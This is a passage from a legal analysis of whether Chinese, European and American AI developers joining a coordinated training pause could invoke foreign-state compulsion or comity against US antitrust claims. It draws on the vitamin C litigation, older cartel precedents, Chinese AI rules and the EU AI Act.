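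The Second Circuit had relied on *United States v. Pink* (1942), in which the Supreme Court did treat a foreign government's statement as conclusive. Russia's revolutionary government had nationalised the country's insurance companies by decree in 1918, including one that had a branch with assets in the United States. In 1933 the Soviet government assigned those assets to the US government, which sued to recover them. The outcome depended on whether the decree covered property outside Russia, and the Russian justice commissariat declared that it did.

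Ginsburg considered *Pink* unusual. It predated Rule 44.1, and the US government had obtained the declaration through diplomatic channels. Nothing suggested that the Soviet government had ever said otherwise, and expert evidence supported the declaration. Clarke goes further and argues that *Pink* concerned the executive branch's power to make a settlement with another government without interference from New York law, and was hardly about deference at all. A foreign government's declaration about a training limit would look more like the one in *Pink* if the US government had requested it during negotiations over a pause than if a developer's lawyers had requested it during a lawsuit.

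The Court did not decide whether Chinese law had required the price fixing, how the Chinese rules affected the manufacturers' liability, or how much weight "respectful consideration" implies. The US government had wanted substantial weight to be the normal starting point, but Ginsburg mentioned such weight only when discussing the treaties. Howe, in *Opinion analysis*, called the ruling a victory for Animal Science, a Texas company that uses vitamin C in livestock supplements, though the victory did not last.

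The ruling makes it harder for a developer to get a lawsuit dismissed early, because a plausible brief from its government is no longer enough by itself. If the plaintiffs have documents that suggest the brief is wrong, the judge may let them demand more documents from the developer before deciding what the foreign law required.

### How the judges assessed the Ministry in 2021

Ginsburg listed five considerations:

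- how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is
- when and why the government made it
- how transparent the country's legal system is
- what role and authority its author has
- whether it fits what the government has said before.

Justice Ginsburg's 2018 opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome did not rank the factors courts should weigh when a foreign government describes its own law. By one database's count, 72 later cases cite the ruling. The Second Circuit's 2021 decision in the same case, which concerned vitamin C exports, is especially relevant to a pause because the judges had to assess a Chinese ministry's claim that it had required competitors to coordinate.

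**Clarity, thoroughness and support.** The Ministry made four submissions to the trial court between 2006 and 2009. In its 2006 brief, it sometimes described the abolished 1997 rules in the present tense. Judge Nardini, writing for the Second Circuit majority, thought this weakened only the argument about compulsion. He found the Ministry's account of the duty to coordinate coherent and based on the relevant regulations. Judge Wesley, in dissent, objected that the Ministry had mixed up the two sets of rules and had not addressed the suspension clause or the manufacturers' right to resign from the subcommittee. His criticism is stronger, because those two provisions most undermined the Ministry's reading and the Ministry was well placed to explain them.

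**Context and purpose.** The Ministry wrote all four submissions for the lawsuit and had signed an agreement with the manufacturers and the Chamber to pursue a common defence. Clarke adds that it refused to let any of its officials testify. Nardini took the Ministry's account of compulsion "with more than a grain of salt". He still gave it some credit because China had never officially appeared in a US court before and was defending its broader right to regulate its own companies. Wesley did not see how a first appearance made a self-serving statement more reliable. A government that appears for the first time cares about the outcome, but that also gives it more reason to slant its account.

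**Transparency.** Nardini thought that because China's legal system is opaque, an American judge needs more help understanding it but is less able to check whether that help is accurate. He gave this factor no significant weight, and Wesley did not discuss it.

**Role and authority** was the factor that most favored the Ministry. The Ministry is part of the State Council, China's central government, and the purchasers did not dispute that it was the country's highest authority on foreign trade. Officials in Beijing had helped edit the brief. Nardini gave the Ministry's position considerable weight, while Wesley did not discuss it. At the Supreme Court, Fletcher had suggested that a ministry deserves more deference when it interprets regulations it administers itself. By that reasoning, a trade ministry's letter about a training limit would carry less weight if a technology regulator had set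 the limit.

**Consistency.** In 2002 China told the World Trade Organization that from that January it "gave up export administration of . . . vitamin C". The Ministry dismissed this in 2009 as a general description from a different context. Phillips later gave the Supreme Court a fuller explanation, saying that China had stopped setting prices directly but had kept minimum export prices, which the companies negotiated and the government enforced.

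Nardini similarly read the 2002 statement as compatible with a transfer of power from the Ministry to the Chamber. If the two accounts did conflict, he thought China might have exaggerated its reforms when describing them to the World Trade Organization, just as it might now be exaggerating the compulsion. He thought any contradiction weakened only the compulsion defence, not the finding of a true conflict.

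Wesley noted that China had made the statement under a heading about export restrictions through licensing "or other means". A minimum price enforced by customs seems to be that kind of restriction, so it is hard to believe both accounts. Clarke thinks the Ministry may well have been more truthful in court than China had been at the World Trade Organization. The inconsistency still gave judges a good reason to consider more than the Ministry's own account.

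Nardini used the Ministry's submissions mainly to confirm a reading he had already reached from the regulations and other records, including reports in which the US Trade Representative told Congress that China maintained price controls on several products. He relied on the Ministry more directly to interpret terms such as "voluntary restraint" and "industry self-discipline", and to conclude that manufacturers who resigned from the subcommittee still had to coordinate. Wesley objected that the Ministry had not argued this about non-members. But the Ministry had written in 2009 that exporters could not "abstain from" coordination, which gives Nardini some support.

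### Does the test work for Chinese law?

Clarke, who filed a brief supporting the purchasers, thinks Chinese law is hard for American courts to determine but sees no alternative to trying. He points out that many US courts had already given foreign governments respectful but not conclusive deference for years, apparently without incident. He therefore thinks the Ministry exaggerated when it warned that anything less than conclusive deference could cause an international incident.

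Clarke also pointed to evidence that makes the task harder. The manufacturers' expert, Shen Sibao, had written that official requirements in China may be given orally, even by telephone, and that they bind companies because of the rank of the person who gives them. Clarke observed that this makes Chinese law a set of commands within a hierarchy, which is not the picture of the rule of law that China wants to present abroad.

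If Shen was right, a judge who reads only published rules could miss a binding instruction to stop training. Rule 44.1 allows the judge to hear evidence of an instruction given by telephone, but the lack of a written text is a problem under Nardini's test for a true conflict. A developer that had received only an oral instruction might do better to plead compulsion, a defense that succeeded for the oil producers in Venezuela.

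Foreign governments are filing briefs in US courts more often, and Eichensehr (2019), in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, considers the ruling important guidance for judges who receive them. But she thinks it leaves significant questions about deference unresolved, including the existing debates about what "respectful consideration" means. She compares the test with *Skidmore*, an older doctrine under which a US agency's view carries only as much weight as its power to persuade. Scholars disagree about whether that counts as deference at all. Chief Justice Roberts expressed a similar doubt at oral argument, noting that people usually say "with all due respect" before telling someone they are wrong.

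The 2021 decision supports Eichensehr's concern. Nardini and Wesley applied the same test to the same submissions but disagreed about whether to give them any deference. Ginsburg's list includes no method for resolving conflicts between considerations, as when a statement comes from a very senior authority with an obvious interest in the case. That makes the result hard to predict, but Clarke could fairly answer that the Second Circuit's 2016 rule was predictable only because it let judges ignore contrary evidence.

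### Two statements about a training limit

Suppose American subscribers sue a Chinese developer in June over its part in a twelve-month pause. In one version of the case, the regulator that licenses AI developers had published an order in January. The regulator cited its legal powers and told the developer to agree with foreign developers on a common training limit no higher than 10^26 operations, or lose its licence.

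In the other version, the regulator published nothing, but in September it wrote to the court that it had instructed the developer by telephone in January to join the pause. In both versions, the Chinese government told an international meeting in March that its developers were taking part voluntarily.

| Consideration | Order published in January | Letter written in September |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, thoroughness and support | Strong: the duty, the limit, the penalty and the legal basis are all in the text | Weak: the claim is clear, but no document from January supports it |
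| Context and purpose | Strong: there was no lawsuit to influence | Weak: the regulator has a reason to protect the developer from treble damages |
| Transparency of the legal system | Fair: the judge can read the order but may not know how officials apply it | Weak: the judge needs the regulator's help but cannot easily check it |
| Role and authority | Strong: the regulator is responsible for licensing | Strong: the same regulator is speaking, if the official who signed had authority |
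| Consistency with past positions | Fair: the March statement conflicts with the order, but the order came first | Weak: the government's only earlier public statement contradicts the letter |

A judge would not simply add up these ratings, because the Supreme Court gave the considerations no fixed weights. The order also has an advantage the table leaves out. It is the law in dispute, so the judge can read it directly instead of relying on someone's description.

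Wesley would probably give the letter little weight, since he refused to defer to the Ministry even though it could point to published regulations. Nardini might respect the regulator's authority, but in 2021 he had regulations and industry records to support his reading. The developer could support the letter with a record of the call, internal emails from January or an official willing to testify. It would also need to explain the March statement convincingly.

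The letter would be most useful if the regulator had also published an order containing an unclear term. Suppose the January order had told developers to exercise "self-discipline" in training, which an American judge might read as a request. Nardini accepted the Ministry's explanation that "self-discipline" could refer to a duty, even though the Supreme Court had told him not to treat the Ministry's views as conclusive. A regulator that gave the same explanation, with examples from before the lawsuit, would have a reasonable chance of persuading a judge.

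## Would Chinese and European firms in a pause be acting under orders?

By early December 2026, neither China nor the European Union had publicly ordered any developer to stop training. A firm that joined a pause at that point would have had no order to show an American judge. The Chinese government could quickly write a training halt into law. The European Commission can force a model off the market, but its authority over training is doubtful.

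### What Chinese law demands of a developer

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators issue narrow rules for particular technologies and risks. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists the binding rules in force that February. Several, such as those on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, apply to "internet-based information services", so they govern what a company offers its users but mostly don't cover its research.

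China's most important rules for model developers are the Interim Measures of 2023, which White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* calls the country's first specific regulation on generative AI services. A company whose public service could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator can keep a model off the Chinese market by not accepting the filing. The Measures restrict where training data may come from but set no limit on computing power, and they exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could use them to show that it had to delay a release, but not that it had to stop a training run.

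The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is even less useful to a defendant. According to Bird & Bird's *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law*, its new Article 20 promises state support for research into AI theory and algorithms and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. Plaintiffs would quote the promise of support, and nothing in the article forbids a developer from training a larger model.

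China's ethics rules reach further into research. National measures from 2023 require institutions that do sensitive research to have an ethics committee, and require outside experts to review some kinds of AI project as well. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Beijing-based Concordia AI, has since reported on ethics review regulations specifically for AI (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). A committee could refuse to approve a project, but if it belongs to the developer, its refusal looks more like a company decision than a government order.

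Article 17 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or new products, which fairly describes a pause. The law exempts some agreements, including some that serve the public interest, but the developer has to show that its agreement qualifies. Without a government order to pause, a Chinese developer might therefore be breaking both US and Chinese law, and it could hardly argue that the two conflict.

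### Who could order a halt?

A binding limit on training would most safely come from the national legislature or the State Council, China's cabinet. Under Chinese legislative law, a ministry may not impose new duties on companies through its own rules without a basis in a statute or State Council measure. It also cannot create a new type of licence by itself, so permits for large training runs would need a higher authority. The State Council can move fast. Two decrees it issued on foreign pressure in spring 2026 took effect on publication.

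China may be planning legislation that covers AI training. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (November 2026) summarised press reports that officials were planning a law on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards that would apply from development onwards. The reports gave no timetable. A law on computing power could provide the legal basis that a training limit now lacks, but it might equally be meant to expand computing power.

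On 16 October, Beijing proposed binding export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access over the internet through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the rules take effect, they could excuse a Chinese developer for withholding a model from a foreign data centre, but not for never training it. They might still reduce damages, because American customers could not blame the pause for the loss of a model that China would not have allowed to be exported anyway.

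### Phone calls, pledges and shareholdings

Chinese officials also influence companies without publishing anything. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the Ministry led closed-door talks from June 2026 on restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies involved. At that stage officials had made no decision and published no rule. A year earlier, the Cyberspace Administration had reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. Such an instruction could limit training as effectively as a decree, because companies need chips to train models.

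An instruction by telephone can count as a requirement, but the developer would have to prove both the instruction and the threat behind it. The threat is easier to make credible, because a commercial online service in China needs a telecommunications licence as well as the algorithm filing, and a developer that lost either would lose much of its domestic business. The instruction is harder to prove, for the reasons that made the regulator's September letter so weak in the earlier example. A request made in a meeting, with no stated consequence, is encouragement even if everyone there took it seriously.

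The export plans also give plaintiffs an argument. Officials consulted the companies in private and then published detailed proposals for comment, so a plaintiff could ask why the same government would impose something as drastic as a training halt by telephone. The developer might answer that a public order would have revealed China's negotiating position or alarmed investors. A judge might believe that, but would probably want an official to confirm it.

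China's AI safety framework and industry pledges only encourage companies to act safely. The national cybersecurity standards committee publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered its third version in September 2026. The second version listed more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, such as a way to roll back to an earlier version during development, and called for stronger industry self-regulation (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that several ministries support. Neither the framework nor the commitments set a penalty for training too large a model.

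In the vitamin C case, Judge Nardini accepted that "industry self-discipline" could refer to a legal duty, which is a reason not to dismiss such texts too quickly. But the vitamin C exporters could also point to an official notice and customs checks, and an AI developer that had signed a pledge would have nothing similar.

Some of the restraint by Chinese AI firms is company policy. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that DeepSeek published a risk policy around the start of December with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its new M4 model and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions. If these companies later joined a pause, their earlier caution would suggest that they had their own reasons to slow down.

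State shareholdings add little to a compulsion defence. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors, and local government funds have invested in Zhipu. If a state-appointed director voted against a training run, that would be a shareholder's decision, not a government order. But if the director passed on a regulator's threat at a board meeting, the minutes would be contemporaneous evidence of it, which the vitamin C manufacturers lacked.

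### "Fear-mongering"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his plan, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the American calls for a slowdown. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In the Chinese-language report by Wu and Cao (2026), *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, Guo uses milder wording and criticises people who spread "threat narratives", an objection to how the Americans had described the danger.

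The Ministry more bluntly called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The essay had also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, so the Ministry had other reasons to object besides the slowdown. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese commentators described the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down.

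These statements would do the most damage to a developer that joined a pause in the autumn of 2026 and later claimed to have acted on a confidential instruction. The plaintiffs would quote Guo and ask why a government that publicly dismissed the idea had privately ordered it. A supporting letter from the Ministry would be especially awkward, since the judge would compare it with the Ministry's own remarks about hegemony.

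Guo's remarks would matter much less if China issued a formal order in, say, 2027. He was describing policy, which governments can change, and did not say what Chinese law required of anyone. His remarks might even help a developer with one part of its defence. Courts are suspicious of a company that arranges for a government to compel it, and it would be hard to argue that Chinese companies had written an order that their government had seemed so unlikely to give.

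Some official Chinese statements do favour international AI rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including the foreign ministry's support in 2023 for discussing an international AI governance institution under the United Nations. MIRI, a research institute in California that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, has an interest in finding such signs, but the statements are genuine. A developer could cite them to show that a later order fitted a long-standing Chinese position, but they are too general to show that anyone had to stop training.

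The comity argument is weaker too. If the Chinese government's public position is that AI development should continue, a US ruling against a voluntary pause would not conflict with any Chinese policy on training. China could still object to an American court punishing Chinese companies for their conduct in China, and in 2026 it gave itself new means to object.

### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

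In April 2026 the State Council issued Decree 835 to counter foreign laws that China considers overreaching. The Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is unlawful, considering among other things whether it violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection with the conduct, and whether it harms Chinese interests. If the ministry announces that a measure is unlawful, no organisation or individual may carry it out or help to do so, although a Chinese company can apply for an exemption. The ministry can also send a prohibition order to particular companies.

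A company that disobeys a prohibition order risks fines, exclusion from government procurement, and limits on trade and on sending data abroad. China can blacklist foreign companies that promote or take part in an unlawful measure, freeze their assets, and bar them from doing business with Chinese partners. Anyone in China who suffers a loss because a company carried out the measure can sue that company in a Chinese court.

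*China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), by lawyers at Debevoise, interprets Article 19 of the decree as extending to foreign antitrust measures. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* is less direct. It provides that where a matter involves anti-monopoly law and another Chinese law has its own rule, that rule applies. Either way, the drafters evidently expected antitrust disputes to arise. It is less clear whether a private lawsuit counts, because the decree is about measures taken by a foreign state. A subscriber who sues for treble damages is a private party, although the court that enters the judgment is part of the state.

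None of this would show that a developer had been forced into a pause. The decree forbids companies to carry out foreign measures, but a US judgment would come long after the developer had signed the agreement, and nothing in the decree would have stopped the developer from refusing to sign. A US court would also be wary of letting another government defeat an antitrust claim by forbidding compliance afterwards, as the D.C. Circuit was in *Laker*.

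The decree would probably affect evidence first. By late August 2026 the Ministry of Justice had used it twice, both times against EU foreign subsidy investigations, first of the security-equipment maker Nuctech and then of the online retailer JD.com. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* explains that in the JD.com case the ministry objected to demands that Chinese companies hand over information about their operations in China. It did not try to stop the investigation itself. Plaintiffs in a pause case would want the same kind of information, such as training logs and messages to regulators.

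An American judge can order a party to produce documents even if a foreign blocking law forbids it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1987 case about a French statute. The judge would then consider whether the developer had acted in good faith, which is easier to test when the developer could have applied for an exemption. A developer that applied promptly and was refused would be in a better position than one that never applied. The latter would resemble the Chinese company in *Richmark*, which lost after failing to ask its government for permission. CMS found no public example of how the ministry handles exemption applications.

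American members of a pause could also face legal trouble in China if they settled a US case. Antitrust defendants who settle often agree to help the plaintiffs against the remaining defendants. If China's Ministry of Justice had declared the US case unlawful, an American developer that gave the plaintiffs its correspondence with a Chinese developer could be sued in China or put on the blacklist. A company with no business in China might not care, but a chip or cloud supplier with Chinese customers probably would.

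The Ministry's older blocking rules, issued in 2021, are narrower. According to Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, they deal with foreign laws that stop Chinese parties from doing normal business with parties in third countries. A US damages award would not obviously do that, but an injunction barring a Chinese developer from coordinating with a European one might, if the Ministry was willing to treat a training pause as normal business.

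### Can the European Commission stop a training run?

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and it places extra duties on providers of such models. The Commission alone enforces these duties and has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

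Article 93 is the strongest of them. The Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request probably counts as an order. An American judge who read only Article 93 might take the request for encouragement, so a European developer would need to cite the article on fines as well.

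It is unclear whether a request could cover training. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used for research or prototyping. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns its availability on the market. On this reading, the Commission could not act under Article 93 against a developer training a model in the EU, however dangerous, until the model was released.

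The Commission could argue, however, that a request to reduce risk may include a request to suspend training, particularly if the provider is training a successor to a model already on sale. It could point out that providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run.

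However, the exclusion for development before release is explicit, and the Commission would be relying on inference to get around it. A developer that wanted to resist a training halt would have a good case in the EU courts. In an American court, the same developer would have to argue that the Commission did have the power to halt training. The judge might refuse to examine whether the Commission's request was valid, as Judge Wright did with the Venezuelan minister's ban, but that would help the developer only if the Commission had actually made a request.

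A developer could also volunteer for a binding duty to pause. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider of a high-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. A European developer might offer to stop training above a stated limit for twelve months. It would then have a legal duty backed by a penalty, but plaintiffs would say it had asked to be compelled. The duty would also bind only that developer, and nothing in Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to reach an agreement with its competitors.

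### The code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

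In the safety chapter, signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A developer whose tests revealed an unacceptable risk might therefore have to halt a training run. But the developer chose to sign the code, sets the criteria and makes the judgment, so a halt on those grounds would be its own decision. The code also would not explain a promise to rivals to stop even when the developer's own tests found nothing wrong.

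### Why permission is not enough for a European firm

A European developer in a pause would be in a similar position to the London reinsurers in *Hartford Fire*, who lost their comity argument because British law permitted their conduct but did not require it. The AI Act would likewise allow the developer to keep training, so it could obey both European and American law by declining to sign the pause agreement.

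The reinsurers' conduct was at least lawful in their own country. A European developer's might not be, because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement is exempt if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A narrow pause supported by good evidence of danger might meet those conditions. If it didn't, each company could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and the developer would be asking an American judge to respect a European policy that its own conduct had violated.

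### Europe's own compulsion defence

EU competition law has a state compulsion defence, and the EU's highest court has defined it more clearly than the US Supreme Court has defined the American one. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a British bookmaker had complained about the French racecourse companies, whose joint betting organisation held exclusive rights under French law. The Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are not responsible if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves no room for competition, but the rules still apply if the law leaves them some room to compete.

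A year earlier, a lower EU court had considered informal pressure in a case about limits on Japanese car imports into France. Without a binding rule, the companies needed objective and consistent evidence that the authorities had imposed the conduct through "irresistible pressures", such as a threat of measures that would cause them large losses. This test is close to the American requirement of severe sanctions, and a request from a ministry alone would fail both.

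*Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), usually called *CIF*, concerned an Italian consortium of match manufacturers that shared out production quotas under a 1923 law. The Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must set aside a national law that requires companies to break the EU rules. The authority may not punish the companies for what the law required of them before the decision to set it aside became final, but it can punish them if they continue afterwards. If the law only encouraged them to collude or made it easier, the authority can fine them for past conduct too, though it must take the legal background into account.

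If the French government, relying on its responsibility for national security, ordered French developers to join a pause, *Ladbroke* and *CIF* would initially protect them from EU fines. But a competition authority could decide that the order was incompatible with EU law and set it aside. The developers would then have to leave the pause or risk fines. They could also no longer make their best argument in the United States, that French law required them to stay.

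The leading European cases are about the laws of EU member states. A Chinese developer that sold its models in Europe would have to persuade the Commission or a court to apply the same reasoning to an order from Beijing. The principle that companies are responsible only for their own choices would support the developer's argument, but a European authority has more reason to excuse companies for obeying a member state than to let a foreign government restrict the European market.

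### Ordered, encouraged or merely permitted?

In the twelve-month example, the Chinese developer would not have been acting under orders if it had signed in early December 2026. No published rule limited its training, and its government had publicly criticised the American calls to slow down. It could not claim encouragement either, and Chinese competition law may have forbidden the agreement. The developer would be acting under orders if the State Council issued a decree that required developers to join the pause, stated the limit and set a penalty. An informal instruction would move it from permitted to encouraged, and to ordered only if it could prove that the instruction was backed by a threat.

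The European developer would be permitted but not ordered to stop training, and only if the pause satisfied EU competition law. It could make its own halt a legal duty by offering binding commitments to the Commission, but the agreement with its rivals would remain voluntary. To give it a proper compulsion defence, the EU would probably have to pass new legislation on training, which takes far longer than issuing a decree in Beijing.

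The American developer would not be under orders either. On the day Guo spoke of fear-mongering, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

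## Are American firms protected when their foreign partners are?

American firms are probably not protected when their foreign partners are. If the Chinese government had ordered the Chinese developer to join the twelve-month pause, and a US court dismissed the claims against that developer on grounds of compulsion or comity, the American developer would still be a defendant. It signed the same agreement, but no Chinese regulator threatened its business, and the training it stopped was in American data centres. The 2021 vitamin C ruling does not settle the American developer's position, because all the defendants in that case were Chinese and had made their agreements in China.

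The closest precedents involve American companies that worked with foreign governments or with officially backed foreign companies. Courts have usually looked at what the American companies themselves did.

### Sisal from Yucatán

In the early twentieth century, more than 80 per cent of the twine that bound American grain crops was made from sisal, a plant fibre grown in Mexico. Three banks in New York and New Orleans had financed an attempt to monopolise the trade. When it collapsed, they took over 400,000 bales stored in the United States as security for their loans, just as competition was driving prices down. According to the complaint in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Sisal Sales Corp* (1927), the banks then set out to control the market themselves so they could sell their bales at a profit.

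The banks' first plan failed because there was too much fibre, even though Mexico and Yucatán had passed laws that favoured their company. They tried again with two companies. A Mexican company, helped by the banks' money and more favourable laws, became the only buyer from the growers. An American company, Sisal Sales, became the Mexican company's exclusive selling agent worldwide.

The trial judge dismissed the government's case under the 1909 *American Banana* decision because much of the scheme depended on Mexican law. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice McReynolds accepted that foreign legislation had helped the conspirators, but wrote that they had produced the forbidden results in the United States "by their own deliberate acts, here and elsewhere". He contrasted this with a complaint only about what another government had done at the request of private parties.

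The Court ruled only on the complaint, so nobody had yet proved these facts. A modern court would probably protect the lobbying, but not the joint buying and selling. Likewise, a lawful request to China for a training halt would not make an American developer's own agreement with Chinese and European rivals lawful.

### Canada's wartime metal buyer

Henry Leir, a metals trader, tried to build an American business in vanadium, which hardens steel. His partnership, Continental Ore, accused Union Carbide and another company of monopolising the market, and said that they and their associates sold more than 99 per cent of the vanadium products in the country.

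Part of Continental's claim was about Canada, where it had shipped a vanadium compound to a customer every month from March to December 1942. Canada's wartime Metals Controller then gave a Canadian subsidiary of Union Carbide the exclusive right to buy vanadium for Canadian industry, and in January 1943 Continental lost the business. Continental complained to the Controller, who referred it to a Union Carbide company. It offered to prove that Union Carbide had directed the subsidiary's decision, and that the two American defendants had divided between them the sales Continental lost.

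The trial judge kept this evidence from the jury because he thought the Canadian government controlled the whole matter. The Ninth Circuit agreed, calling the subsidiary an arm of that government. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cont'l Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp* (1962) rejected this reasoning and ordered a new trial. Justice White found no sign that any Canadian official had told the subsidiary to stop buying from Continental, or would have approved of a joint effort to monopolise the trade. The subsidiary had used its own discretion to make a choice that Canadian law permitted but did not require.

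Continental never served the Canadian subsidiary, so the subsidiary's own liability was not before the Court. White considered the American companies' conduct without first deciding whether their Canadian agent was protected. A plaintiff in a pause case would cite that approach to keep the American developer in the suit after the Chinese developer had left.

The precedent is limited because Canada had not ordered anyone to exclude Continental. If it had, the Canadian government might have caused the lost sales there, regardless of what the American companies wanted. A genuine Chinese order could similarly explain why a Chinese model never appeared, but not why an American company stopped training its own.

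### Swiss watches

The Swiss watchmakers case is closer to a pause because it involved limits on production and technology. In 1954 the Department of Justice sued Swiss watch associations and American watch companies and importers in New York. Under an agreement called the Collective Convention, the Swiss industry restricted exports of watch parts and watchmaking machinery, which made it harder for rivals abroad to build up production. The government also accused American participants of accepting limits on watchmaking in the United States.

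The Swiss government approved of the arrangement, but Judge Cashin ruled against the defendants in 1962 because approval did not turn a private agreement into an act of state. He added that he could have done nothing if Swiss law had required the defendants' conduct.

Switzerland objected to the order that followed, which it saw as interference with its regulation of the industry. In 1965 the court changed the order so that the companies could do whatever Swiss law required of them in Switzerland. The court also made clear that the order did not restrict the Swiss government.

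The change in the Swiss case protected Swiss authority within Switzerland but did not allow the American companies to restrict production at home. A judge could end a pause the same way, with an injunction that frees the American developer from the training limit while allowing the Chinese developer to keep obeying its regulator.

### The uranium cartel

In 1972 uranium producers from Canada, Australia, South Africa and France, together with the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, began dividing markets and setting minimum prices. Several of their governments supported the cartel. The United States had effectively closed its reactors to foreign uranium, so the producers were competing for a small market elsewhere. The world price rose from about $6 a pound to about $40 by 1976, although the oil crisis also contributed.

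The one American member, Gulf Oil, had joined through a Canadian subsidiary and said that the Canadian government had compelled it to take part. The Department of Justice charged Gulf with a misdemeanour but charged none of the foreign producers. Gulf pleaded no contest in 1978 and paid a fine of $40,000, so no court ruled on its defence. The small fine suggests that prosecutors gave some weight to the foreign governments' role.

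Westinghouse, which had promised electricity companies far more uranium than it owned, sued 29 American and foreign producers for treble damages. Nine foreign producers never appeared in court, and four governments asked the judges to respect their interests. In 1980 the Seventh Circuit let the case proceed and criticised those governments for "subserviently" presenting the absent companies' case. Canada and Australia had passed rules to stop Americans from obtaining documents about the uranium cartel. The remaining American defendants had to defend the suit or settle, as most had done by 1981.

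Gulf's position shows how an American developer might get partial protection. If the developer ran a data centre in China through a subsidiary, a Chinese order could compel the subsidiary to stop training there. The parent could then raise the compulsion defence for that part of the halt, but it would need a different defence for stopping training at its data centres in the United States.

### Oil companies and OPEC

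The nearest modern cases come from the oil industry. Judges have been reluctant to hear antitrust claims that challenge OPEC's production policy. In 2011 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court in New Orleans, dismissed a suit by petrol retailers against oil producers, most of them owned at least in part by OPEC states. American companies had less protection in the Ninth Circuit's *D'Augusta v. American Petroleum Institute* (2024), although they won the case.

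The drivers who sued in *D'Augusta* alleged that the American companies agreed among themselves to cut production after Russia and Saudi Arabia flooded the market in March 2020. They also alleged that when prices kept falling, the companies asked President Trump to broker a truce, and that the two countries demanded American cuts in return. Putin announced that the market needed a collective cut of 10 million barrels a day, and the US energy secretary said American output would fall by nearly 2 million.

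The court held that it had no jurisdiction over the claims about the President and the two foreign states. It did have jurisdiction over the claim that the companies had made their own agreement, but it dismissed that claim because the drivers had not said which companies cut production, when, or by how much. Demand for oil had also collapsed in the pandemic, which was an obvious reason to cut production.

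In *Suing Over the Price of Gas*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, Dodge criticised the court's reasoning in *D'Augusta*. He agreed that courts should not review the President's decision to negotiate, but argued that the act of state doctrine should not have helped the oil companies. The drivers were suing American companies for what they did in the United States, and a judge could have ruled on that without calling any Russian or Saudi decision invalid. The court never mentioned *Kirkpatrick*, the 1990 decision that limits the doctrine to cases where a judge would have to call a foreign government's official act invalid. Dodge is right on this point, and another court of appeals could easily decline to follow *D'Augusta*.

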